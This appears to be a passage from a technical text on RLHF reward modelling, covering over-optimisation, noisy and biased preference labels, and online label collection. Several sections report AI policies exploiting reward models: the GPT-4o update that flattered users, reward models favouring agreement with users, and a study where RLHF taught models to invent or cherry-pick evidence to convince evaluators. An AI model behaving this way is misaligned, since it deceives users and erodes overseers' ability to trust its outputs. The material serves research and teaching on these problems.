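There is little evidence from human judges. After PPO training on the Bayesian reward model, two experts compared the policy with its starting model on 50 pairs. On average, the new policy won 51%, tied 18% and lost 31%, but one expert's verdicts were much closer to even than the other's. Training probably helped, but the comparison doesn't show that an ordinary reward model would have done worse. With a second starting model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell from 72.5% to 60.7% after training.

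### Monitoring the summariser

Even with these remedies, the team still has to watch the run. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* points out that the training reward can keep climbing after other evaluations have peaked, so the team has to set aside some of its 15,200 training pairs before it starts.

A sensible split would be 9,000 pairs for the main reward model, 5,000 for a second one and money for 1,200 new comparisons during training. If the trend that Stiennon and colleagues measured holds, this split would lower the main reward model's accuracy by about 0.8 of a percentage point. The second reward model never trains the policy, so the policy isn't directly optimised to raise its scores. It should start from a different language model and, if possible, learn from different labellers, because otherwise it will share many of the first one's mistakes. With far fewer than 5,000 labels, it would be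 close to the threshold below which Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing.

During the run, the team can save a copy of the policy whenever $d$ reaches 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and so on, and plot both reward models' average scores on the same posts against $d$. The first model's score usually climbs in a nearly straight line. If the second model's score flattens while the first's keeps rising, the policy is probably learning the first model's errors. If a controller holds the KL divergence at a target, the points will cluster around one value of $d$, so the team should also plot both scores against the number of updates.

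The human comparisons are most useful around the point where the two lines separate. Labellers should compare two saved policies directly, such as those at $d = 2$ and $d = 3$, because comparing each with the starting model and taking the difference would require about four times as many judgments for the same precision. With 300 comparisons, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 58% to 42%, so the 1,200 available comparisons are enough for four such tests. If the result is close to even, the table of missed peaks is a reason to keep the earlier policy.

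The project lead should also use the 900 reserved test labels at this point, and judge some of those pairs personally as before.

Length and style are easy to track. For every saved policy, a short program can report the average length, the share of sentences copied from the post and the most common opening words. RLHF Book lists verbose, confident-sounding answers and repeated rare tokens as typical signs of trouble. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to read fifty summaries and check whether quality has fallen. Correcting for length failed to reduce over-optimisation in the 2024 experiments with DPO and may have made it worse.

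The team can stop early by going back to the best saved policy, so the run can safely continue past the peak. The team has to leave the 800 comparisons reserved for the final test unused until it has chosen that policy. The policy that did best in the earlier comparisons was probably a little lucky, so those results will overstate how good it is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests for the final system.

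## Tracing and correcting the effects of bad labels

Suppose the saved policies write longer and longer summaries that people don't prefer. To find the cause, the project lead can take a few hundred labelled pairs in which one summary is much longer and judge them without seeing the recorded choices. If labellers chose the longer summary 65% of the time and the lead chose it 50% of the time, the labels are the likely cause. If both chose it about half the time but the reward model scores it higher in 80% of the pairs, the reward model has learned a bias towards length that the labels don't support. If the labellers, the lead and the reward model all agree, the policy is probably writing summaries of lengths that no label covers, which is over-optimisation.

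When the labels are at fault, the remedy depends on whether the mistakes are random, concentrated on hard pairs or consistently in one direction.

### Random mistakes

Suppose 90% of careful readers would prefer summary A to summary B, but slips of the hand reverse 20% of all labels. If $p$ is the true preference and $\varepsilon$ is the share of labels reversed, the observed preference is

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

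A reward model fitted to enough of these labels will predict 74%. The gap between its two scores falls from ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. A still scores higher than B, and every other pair also keeps its order as long as slips reverse fewer than half of the labels, because $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p-\tfrac12)$ then has the same sign as $p-\tfrac12$.

The mistakes do slow learning. For close pairs, the same precision requires about 2.8 times as many labels, a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. For a pair with a 90% preference, the factor is nearly 6, because clean labels for that pair would mostly agree.

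Random mistakes also shrink the reward gap most for the clearest preferences. No pair can have an observed preference above 80%, so no gap can exceed ln 4, or 1.39. If 99% of readers prefer one summary, the gap falls from 4.60 to 1.35, which is not much more than the 1.05 for the 90% pair. The policy then loses too little reward for its worst summaries. Lowering the KL penalty gives every gap more weight, but it doesn't restore the proportions between them.

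### Mistakes on hard pairs

Labelers make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, but many of these mistakes do little harm. If careful readers would split evenly between two summaries, reversing labels changes nothing. If the summaries are almost equally good, learning the wrong order makes the policy only slightly worse.

But a pair can be hard to judge even though one summary is much worse. The worse summary may contain an invented name that labellers would notice only if they read a long post to the end. If hurried labellers reverse 55% of the labels on such pairs, a true preference of 90% becomes an observed preference of 46%. The reward model then learns to prefer the worse summary, and more labels of the same kind won't correct it. The average error rate can hide this problem, because it would still be 20% if labellers reversed 55% of the labels on a fifth of the pairs and about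 11% on the rest.

### Consistent bias

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a confident summary with a mistake in it to a cautious summary without one. With 100 labels on such pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and the reward model may not learn the preference at all. With 10,000 labels, the margin falls to 1 point and the reward model learns the preference almost exactly, so collecting more labels makes it more likely to give the summary with the mistake a higher score.

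Policy training then amplifies the bias. If labellers prefer the confident, mistaken summary 60% of the time, the reward model scores it 0.41 higher than the cautious one. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the confident summary by $e^{0.41/0.05}$, or roughly 3,300. If the starting model wrote one confident, mistaken summary for every 99 cautious ones, the best policy would write the mistaken kind 97% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the share would be 37%. Real runs stop before they reach the best policy, but they move in this direction, so a modest majority among labellers can produce a behaviour that the policy shows almost every time.

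### Experiments with corrupted labels

Afsharrad and colleagues found fairly small effects when they corrupted labels from HelpSteer2, which rate preferences on a seven-step scale. Their ordinal reward model, based on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, reached 84.3% accuracy on RewardBench when trained on the original labels, 80.4% when they replaced a quarter of the labels with random ones, and 75.7% when they replaced half. With entirely random labels, accuracy was 53.2%, close to chance.

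These results are less impressive than they look, because a random label often favours the right response. Three of the seven steps favour one response, three favour the other and one is a tie. Replacing half of the labels with random ones therefore reverses only about 21% of all labels and turns another 7% into ties.

In a second test, the researchers moved labels up or down by one step. Even when they moved every label, accuracy was 84.6%. They call this noise systematic, but each label was equally likely to move in either direction, and one step can't turn a preference for one response into a preference for the other. The result suggests that mistakes about the strength of a preference matter little, but it isn't evidence that the method can withstand a consistent bias. Accuracy was lower (80.8%) when they moved three quarters of the labels than when they moved all of them, so differences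 of a few points may be chance. The researchers didn't train a policy with any of these reward models.

The damage to a policy can be much larger. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a formula to score each pair on features such as the length of its responses, and reversed the label whenever the score exceeded a threshold. The errors therefore followed a pattern that a model could learn, which makes them more like consistent bias than accidental mistakes.

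They then used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter policy on two datasets: UltraFeedback, which contains a language model's ratings of responses, and HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF chat data. The table shows how often the policy's implicit reward model ranked clean test pairs correctly, and how often the policy beat its starting model as judged by DeepSeek-V3, counting ties as half a win.

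| Labels reversed | HH_Golden, ranking accuracy | HH_Golden, win rate | UltraFeedback, ranking accuracy | UltraFeedback, win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 98.9% | 87% | 68.2% | 67% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34% | 61.8% | 60% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30% | 58.6% | 56% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21% | 55.4% | 65% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 27% | 51.9% | 64% |

On HH_Golden, reversing a tenth of the labels made the policy worse than its starting model, although it still ranked 93.5% of the test pairs correctly. On UltraFeedback, a policy that could barely rank pairs better than chance still won 64% of its comparisons. Ranking accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the policy in both cases. (The UltraFeedback policy with no reversed labels trained on a larger set that included close pairs, so the other rows aren't directly comparable with it.)

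The two datasets probably give different results because the preferred and rejected responses in HH_Golden come from clearly different distributions, so a reversed label rewards a recognisably worse kind of response. Xu and colleagues think this makes overfitting more damaging. With larger policies on UltraFeedback, raising the share of reversed labels from 20% to 40% did lower the win rate, from 63% to 56% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 46% to 35% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

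### How noisy are public datasets?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that about 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, along with 48% in SHP, a dataset based on Reddit users' votes, and under 4% in HelpSteer. Each estimate is the share of examples flagged by Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels a classifier confidently contradicts.

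These figures can't be rates of random error. If 39% of labels were randomly wrong, two labellers would agree only 52% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF. Even this poor agreement would imply an error rate of only about 25% if both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes.

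Part of the explanation may be that Pan and colleagues label single responses, not pairs. Their count of 321,600 examples for HH-RLHF is twice the 160,800 comparisons in its training set, so they seem to have split each comparison into a good response and a bad one. But the preferred response can still be poor if the other one was worse. If both responses are random draws and the labeller always picks the better one, the chosen response will be below the median a quarter of the time. A classifier that measured quality perfectly would then contradict a quarter of the labels, even though every comparison was right.

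The low figure for HelpSteer is also hard to interpret, because a classifier will rarely contradict labels that are nearly all the same. The researchers converted HelpSteer's helpfulness scores into two classes, and their reported prediction errors imply that about nine in ten examples fall into the same class.

The estimate is even less reliable when labellers have genuinely different preferences. If most like detailed summaries and a few like short ones, the classifier learns the majority's taste and may flag the minority's honest choices. It can also learn a bias towards length that nearly all labellers share, and may then flag the few labels unaffected by it. Flags help in choosing which labels to check, but the share of flagged labels isn't an error rate.

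### What raters reward

Length is the best-known bias. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that much of the rise in reward during RLHF came from longer responses. In their tests, a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the supervised model. This suggests that the policies learned little from the reward models except to write longer responses. It doesn't prove that the raters were wrong, because longer responses are sometimes better.

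Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) varied how assertively models wrote and compared crowdworkers' ratings with more careful expert annotations. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text sounded assertive. For the summariser, this bias would favour a summary that states a guess about the writer's motives as fact.

Raters also reward responses that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues used a language model to describe about 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs by features such as truthfulness, authority and agreement with the user. When they fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features, matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors. They also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It usually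 scored a helpful correction higher than a well-written response that agreed with the user, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time.

The same kind of analysis would work on the summariser's labels. The team could record how the two summaries in each pair differ in length, copying, confident wording and sympathy for the person who wrote the post. They could then fit one logistic regression to the labellers' choices and another to the project lead's. A feature that predicts the labellers' choices much more strongly than the lead's is a likely bias.

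### Policies that learn to convince

A policy can also exploit mistakes that labellers make only on hard cases. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes per item to judge answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems. RLHF made people more likely to accept the model's output but didn't make the output more correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

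The policy had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to defend wrong answers with consistent arguments. Its programs were harder to read and more often passed people's simple tests despite being wrong. The researchers hadn't asked for any of this. The time limit made checking difficult. People would probably have caught more errors with an hour for each answer, but few labelling budgets cover that much time.

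Labellers' mistakes on hard pairs can turn into a consistent bias. If labellers catch a wrong name in the first sentence of a response but miss one in the last, training removes the first kind of error and leaves the second. The final policy's errors are then mostly ones that labellers can't see, so its approval rate overstates its quality.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which users' ratings may have helped push a policy towards flattery. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

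The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

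A small change in weighting can tip such a balance. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the primary reward but 0.5 higher on the users' ratings. If the ratings make up a third of the total reward, the honest answer scores about 0.03 higher overall. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, and training pushes the policy toward flattery.

OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because, much like the new reward, it relied on whether people liked the answers they got.

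### Checking the labels that reward models dispute

Relabelling everything would cost as much as the original dataset, so a team needs to find the labels most likely to be wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same data and averaged the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score for each pair. In the fifth of pairs with the lowest averages, the rejected response scored higher on average. Training on those pairs lowered accuracy on held-out data, and reversing the labels of the pairs with the lowest averages raised it.

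For the summariser, the team could divide the training pairs into five parts and score each part with reward models trained on the other four, so that no model checks labels it was trained on. The project lead could then judge the 400 pairs where the scores most strongly contradict the labels. If half of those labels are wrong, correcting them raises the accuracy of the whole set from 84% to about 85.3%. By the earlier rule for the value of a label, this is as useful as adding about 1,200 labels.

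The method assumes that most labels are right and that the mistakes don't follow a pattern the reward models can learn. If all five models have learned to score longer summaries higher, their scores will contradict the labels that favour short ones, and automatically reversing those labels would make the bias worse. A person therefore needs to judge the pairs where the scores contradict the label, along with some where every model confidently agrees with it. Training separate reward models on different labellers' choices can also help, because a bias that only some labellers have will then show up as disagreement between the models.

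Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, a method that automates the filtering. It compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar responses and leaves out the share of examples that fit worst. The researchers reversed some labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and trained policies with GRPO. On HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, the safety score rose from 0.727 with an ordinary reward model to 0.745 with SelectiveRM. The judge counted refusals as safe, so a policy that refused everything would have scored 1. The researchers acknowledge that the filter may fail when wrong labels look like a consistent pattern.

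### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Another approach keeps every label but changes the loss. If a team knows that random slips reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, it can replace the ordinary loss $\ell(z)$, where $z$ is the score gap in favour of the recorded choice, with

$$\tilde\ell(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

In the earlier example of a pair ranked correctly with a gap of 3, the ordinary loss gives a correct label a force of 0.05 and a reversed one 0.95. If a fifth of the labels are reversed, the ordinary loss narrows the gap on average. Under the corrected loss the forces are 0.38 and 1.29, and their average, 0.8 × 0.38 − 0.2 × 1.29, widens the gap by about 0.05, as clean labels would. But this small average is the difference between two large forces, so training is noisier. The correction also assumes that $\varepsilon$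 is known and the same for every pair.

Xu and colleagues estimate $\varepsilon$, the chance that a label is reversed, separately for each pair from features such as response length, and train the estimate together with the policy. The loss is $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the policy's predicted probability of the recorded choice. In the example above, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 reduces the reversed label's force from 0.95 to 0.12. If the estimate for a pair exceeds 50%, training pushes the policy toward the response that the label rejected.

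With 10% of the HH_Golden labels reversed, their method had a win rate of 89%, compared with 83% for a version of DPO that corrects for a single known error rate and 34% for ordinary DPO. With 40% reversed, the figures were 79%, 54% and 27%. The experiment favoured the method, however, because the formula that reversed the labels used response length among its features, and the method looked for errors related to length. A team whose labellers make mistakes for other reasons might gain much less. Correcting for a single error rate can also do harm. On UltraFeedback with 10% of the labels reversed, it led to a win rate of 57%, compared with 60% for ordinary DPO.

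Symmetric losses avoid having to know the rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ always equals the same constant $K$. One example is $\ell(z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, the probability the model gives to the choice that wasn't recorded. With a share $\varepsilon$ of labels reversed, the average loss on a pair is

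$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

The reversals only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the best reward model is the same as with clean labels. In the example with a gap of 3, a correct label and a reversed one both have a force of 0.045, so a single wrong label can't outweigh several correct ones. But correct labels are just as weak when the reward model is confidently wrong, so its early mistakes are slow to undo.

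Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward model which ranks all responses correctly is enough to improve on the starting policy. Their method is designed to produce this ranking, not accurate score gaps, so the team would still have to check calibration before choosing $\beta$. The proof also requires error rates that are below 50% and don't depend on the individual pair. The paper gives the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to those of an older model. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the annotator is wrong on every pair where the older model did better.

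### A small set of clean labels

The amount of noise in a set of labels often can't be determined from those labels alone. If 74% of labels favor one response, the true preference could be 90% with a fifth of the labels reversed, or 74% with no mistakes. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to tell such cases apart.

Their method trains a small network to predict, for each response, the probability that a labeller recorded a good response as bad and the probability of the opposite mistake. It uses these probabilities to correct the labels, then adjusts the probabilities until the corrected labels match the trusted labels on similar responses. The reward model then trains with a corrected loss like the one above, but with separate error probabilities for each response.

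The researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest at rates that varied between responses. On HelpSteer, an ordinary reward model did worse than always guessing the average, with an $R^2$ of −0.19 (a perfect model would score 1). Correcting with one error rate for all responses raised this to 0.10, and the full method reached 0.34. The best competing method that also used the clean labels reached 0.29. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the full method raised $R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.80.

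The gains carried over to policies trained with GRPO. With reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, one policy's safety score on HarmBench rose from 0.67 to 0.79 and another's from 0.52 to 0.70. As with SelectiveRM, safety scores don't measure whether the policies remained helpful. The mistakes were also simulated, and the "clean" labels were the datasets' original ones, so the experiment measures how well the method recovers those labels, which may themselves be wrong.

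This dependence on the trusted labels could help against bias. If labellers favour long summaries and the project lead doesn't, the team can use the lead's labels to correct for it. Pan and colleagues developed CleanRM for ratings of single responses and left comparisons to future work, but a simple version would suit the summariser. Suppose the lead carefully judges 760 pairs, 5% of the training set, and finds that labellers picked the longer summary in 35% of the pairs where the lead prefers the shorter one, and the shorter summary in 10% of the pairs where the lead prefers the longer one. The team can use these two rates to correct the loss. This assumes that the rates are similar within each group, and it corrects only the bias the lead thought to measure. It doesn't correct a bias that the lead shares with the labellers.

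### Curation or volume

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took curation much further in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for which they gathered 40 million preference pairs. People first verified a small set under a strict protocol, using search engines and language models to help check facts. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the verified examples as a guide. For most of the data, the researchers used reward models to keep pairs whose labels were consistent with the verified set and to relabel others. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million of the resulting pairs.

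In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, only 1.8% of a 16-million-pair mixture, scored higher on average across reward model benchmarks than the best earlier open models with 70 billion parameters. This is good evidence that selection matters, although benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to how well policies trained with a reward model will perform. The procedure assumes that the verified labels are right. Filtering by consistency extends their standard, including any bias, to the rest of the data and may remove the choices of people who honestly disagree.

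The summariser has only 15,200 training pairs, so discarding most of them would leave too few to train on. If the labelling mistakes are random, labelling each pair more carefully may be less useful than labelling more pairs, just as three labels on one pair were less useful than one label on each of three pairs. If the mistakes come from a consistent bias, careful labels are more useful, because one careful label can contradict a mistake that three ordinary labels would repeat.

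## Collecting new labels while the policy changes

Once the team has corrected its first labels and trained a first policy, it has to decide what to label next. Suppose it has used 9,200 of the summariser's 15,200 training labels, leaving 6,000. It can use them on pairs of summaries from the starting model, pairs from the new policy, or whichever pairs the reward model's predictions are least certain for.

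More labels on the starting model's summaries would add little. By the trend that Stiennon and colleagues measured, going from 9,200 to 15,200 pairs raises accuracy on such summaries by about 0.8 of a percentage point. Labelling the new policy's summaries looks like a better use of the money. In the reward variance experiment by Razin and colleagues, taking three quarters of the training pairs from the policy raised accuracy on the policy's own responses by about seven percentage points. One reason, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), is that the starting model mostly writes responses that deserve low rewards, so the reward model has seen few good ones and its scores become unreliable in the high-reward range that policy training aims for.

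Labelling the pairs that the reward model is unsure about sounds better still, but the evidence for it is more mixed.

### Anthropic's and Meta's weekly rounds

Anthropic was among the first to retrain a chat assistant repeatedly on new labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes three sets of helpfulness comparisons, each with responses from a better source than the last.

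| Source of the responses | Comparisons |
| --- | --- |
| A 52-billion-parameter model without RLHF | 44,000 |
| The same model, with an early reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 responses | 52,000 |
| Policies trained with RLHF, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 |

The middle step is useful for a small team because it produces better responses without any policy training. But it slows labellers down because they have to wait longer for these responses. When Anthropic's crowdworkers pointed this out, the researchers raised their pay to compensate.

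Crowdworkers preferred the policies trained on all three sets to those trained on only the first two. They also preferred the final assistant's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. The last set contained more high-quality responses than the earlier ones, although the researchers measured quality with their own reward models.

Bai and colleagues caution that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved. The later policies also had more data. To separate the effect of fresh responses from that of volume, the researchers ran a comparison with the dataset size held fixed, and they report that it strengthened their conclusion. Fresh responses don't correct a bias that the labellers share, though, and these crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work.

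Meta worked on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, which Meta collected in weekly batches. Lambert counts 14 batches, or about 100,000 comparisons a week. Labellers wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two versions of the model. Meta trained five successive policies, V1 to V5, using reward models that improved as the labels came in. It collected new labels before each policy because, it said, a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on a new policy's responses.

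According to Meta's own reward models, the policy overtook ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety after V3. GPT-4, a more neutral judge, preferred the latest version to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human judges of helpfulness were less favorable. The largest model won 36% of their comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the rest. These results don't show how much the fresh responses contributed, because the number of labels also grew with every version and Meta added PPO only after V4.

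Meta trained the early versions on the responses the reward model scored highest, and for V3 it used only responses sampled from V2. V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. From then on, Meta also included the best responses from all earlier versions, which it says fixed the problem, though it gives no figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained each reward model on all the labels collected so far but ran DPO only on the latest batches. This makes sense because a reward model has to recognise bad responses of every kind, while DPO learns most from mistakes the policy still makes. Meta also made the prompts harder as the model improved.

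Meta's most useful technique for a small budget was to have labellers compare responses from the new and previous policies in the next batch. Each label helps train the next reward model, and together the labels also test whether the new policy is better than the old one.

How long a round should last is an open question. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a 2022 project that ran two rounds, beginning with 55,000 episodes, with agents that built towers of objects on request. The paper lists the best way to alternate training and labelling as a problem for further research.

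### Updating after every 64 labels

If weekly rounds of labelling work better than collecting all the labels at once, much shorter rounds might work better still. Asghari, Chute and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. They had 200,000 training prompts, in batches of 64, with one label per prompt. They compared four algorithms.

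- *Offline RLHF* collected every label on the starting model's responses, then trained the reward model, then the policy.
- *Periodic RLHF* stopped after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, and retrained both models from their starting points on all the labels so far. The new policy wrote the responses for the next 400 batches.
- *Online RLHF* made a small update to both models after every batch.
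- *Information-directed exploration* did the same but also estimated how uncertain the reward model was, and used this to decide which responses to compare.

In both algorithms that updated after every batch, the policy generated 16 responses to each prompt. Online RLHF picked two of them at random for labelling. After updating the reward model, it trained the policy on the labelled pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest scores. It then generated 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts and also trained on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses from these, without collecting more labels. It therefore generated 32 responses for each label.

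Information-directed exploration searched the 120 possible pairs of sixteen responses for the most informative one. To measure uncertainty, the researchers attached 100 small output networks, or heads, to the reward model's main network. Each head sums the outputs of two networks, one that learns from the labels and one with fixed random weights. Training can cancel out the random part for responses like those in the labelled data, but not for unfamiliar ones. The heads therefore tend to agree where there are plenty of labels and disagree where there are few. They add less than 5% to the model's parameters, so training them takes far less compute than training 100 reward models.

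For every pair, each head predicts the probability that a labeller will choose the first response. The algorithm sends a labeller the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. Suppose all 100 heads predict 50% for pair A, while half of them predict 20% for pair B and the other half predict 80%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but the variance is 0 for A and 0.09 for B. The heads all predict a tie for A, whereas a label on B will show that half of them were probably wrong.

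In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the reward model learns almost nothing from a choice between them. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. Periodic and online RLHF also beat the offline version. The best attempt at updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model, improved somewhat on offline RLHF but wasn't competitive with online RLHF. So a reward model helps even when new labels arrive after every small update.

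### Why online runs collapsed

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got rapidly worse, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". A team can go back to a policy saved before the collapse or lower the learning rate to delay it, but in their tests both remedies gave a worse policy than preventing the collapse. They prevented it by adding a small positive number, $\epsilon$, to every training signal. For a response $y$ compared with another response $y'$, the policy's update is

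$$\Delta\theta = \Big(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi, \pi_\theta)$$

$P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the reward model's predicted probability that a labeller would choose $y$ over $y'$. The last term is a KL penalty, computed token by token, that keeps the policy near $\bar\pi$, a moving average of its recent versions, rather than near the starting model.

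The update uses each pair in both orders. If the reward model gives the better response a 60% chance of winning, the signals without $\epsilon$ are +0.10 for that response and −0.10 for the other. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.02 (an illustrative value), they become +0.12 and −0.08. If the chance is 51%, $\epsilon$ changes the signals from +0.01 and −0.01 to +0.03 and +0.01, so the update makes both responses slightly more likely.

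The paper shows that this works but doesn't prove why. A likely explanation is that lowering a response's probability doesn't determine what the policy will write instead, and some of the lost probability goes to tokens that were previously rare. During training, the policy picks each token from only the five most likely, so the reward model never scores these rare tokens. Their probability can rise unnoticed until some of them enter the top five and the text becomes incoherent.

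When responses are sampled from the full policy, as in the standard policy gradient, adding a constant to every signal has no effect on average because it only changes the baseline. Here, each token is sampled from only the five most likely, so the constant moves probability from rare tokens back to those five. If this explanation is right, a team that samples from all tokens may need a different remedy.

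### Would the gain carry over to people?

A reward model, rather than people, supplied all the labels in this experiment. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, and had been trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and chose between the responses at random with that probability. Its labels were noisy, but the noise had exactly the form that the reward model being trained assumed. The labels had none of the errors that arise when human raters hurry, change their standards or pick a summary because it copies the post.

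The same simulator also evaluated the finished policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator would have appeared to improve, even though people might not have thought it was better.

Some of the tenfold gain may also come from how the policies were trained rather than from the labels. The offline version trained its policy on two random responses to each prompt, whereas the online versions used the best and worst of 16. Even at 32 responses per label, 20,000 labels require 640,000 responses, fewer than the roughly 800,000 that the offline version generated for its 200,000 labels.

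The researchers also project a gain of 1,000 times, with 1 million online labels matching 1 billion offline ones. They fitted this formula for the win rate to each algorithm's results:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The tenfold gain at 20,000 labels was measured in a simulation, but the thousandfold gain at 1 million is a guess made by extending two fitted curves. For the gain to grow that much, $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.6, the gain would reach only about 100 times. The offline projection also extends to 5,000 times as many labels as the largest offline experiment used.

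### Near-ties

The most obvious way to find informative pairs is to look for those where the reward model gives each response about a 50% chance of being preferred. If it gives one response a probability $P$, the information that one label provides about the difference between the two scores is proportional to $P(1-P)$. This falls from 0.25 at 50% to 0.09 at 90%, where the label usually matches the prediction.

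But labels are least reliable on these pairs. Meta asked its labellers how strongly they preferred the response they chose, then measured how often its reward models predicted the choice.

| Labeller's preference | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
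| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

In the bottom row, the models were only slightly more accurate than chance. *Llama 2* adds that people agreed with each other less when responses were similar, and that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the policy.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Suppose the reward model scores a copied summary 1 point above a rewritten one, and careful readers consider them equal. A hundred labels on such pairs would put the difference at 0 ± 0.4, which is enough to show that the reward model is wrong. Those labels are worth collecting even though each reader is equally likely to choose either summary. But if the true difference is 0.1, the team would need about 1,500 labels to tell which summary is better, and the answer would hardly improve the policy.

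A reward model can predict 50% because it has learned that two summaries are equally good or because it hasn't learned how they compare. New labels help only in the second case. Choosing pairs by the variance between the heads' predictions is meant to distinguish the two cases, while choosing them by closeness to 50% doesn't distinguish them.

Near-ties between responses also become more common as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both responses in a pair scored highly. They suggest this is because good responses are harder to tell apart, were rare in the training data, and have similar scores. New labels directly address only the shortage of examples, so later rounds should bring smaller gains.

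### Other tests of choosing pairs

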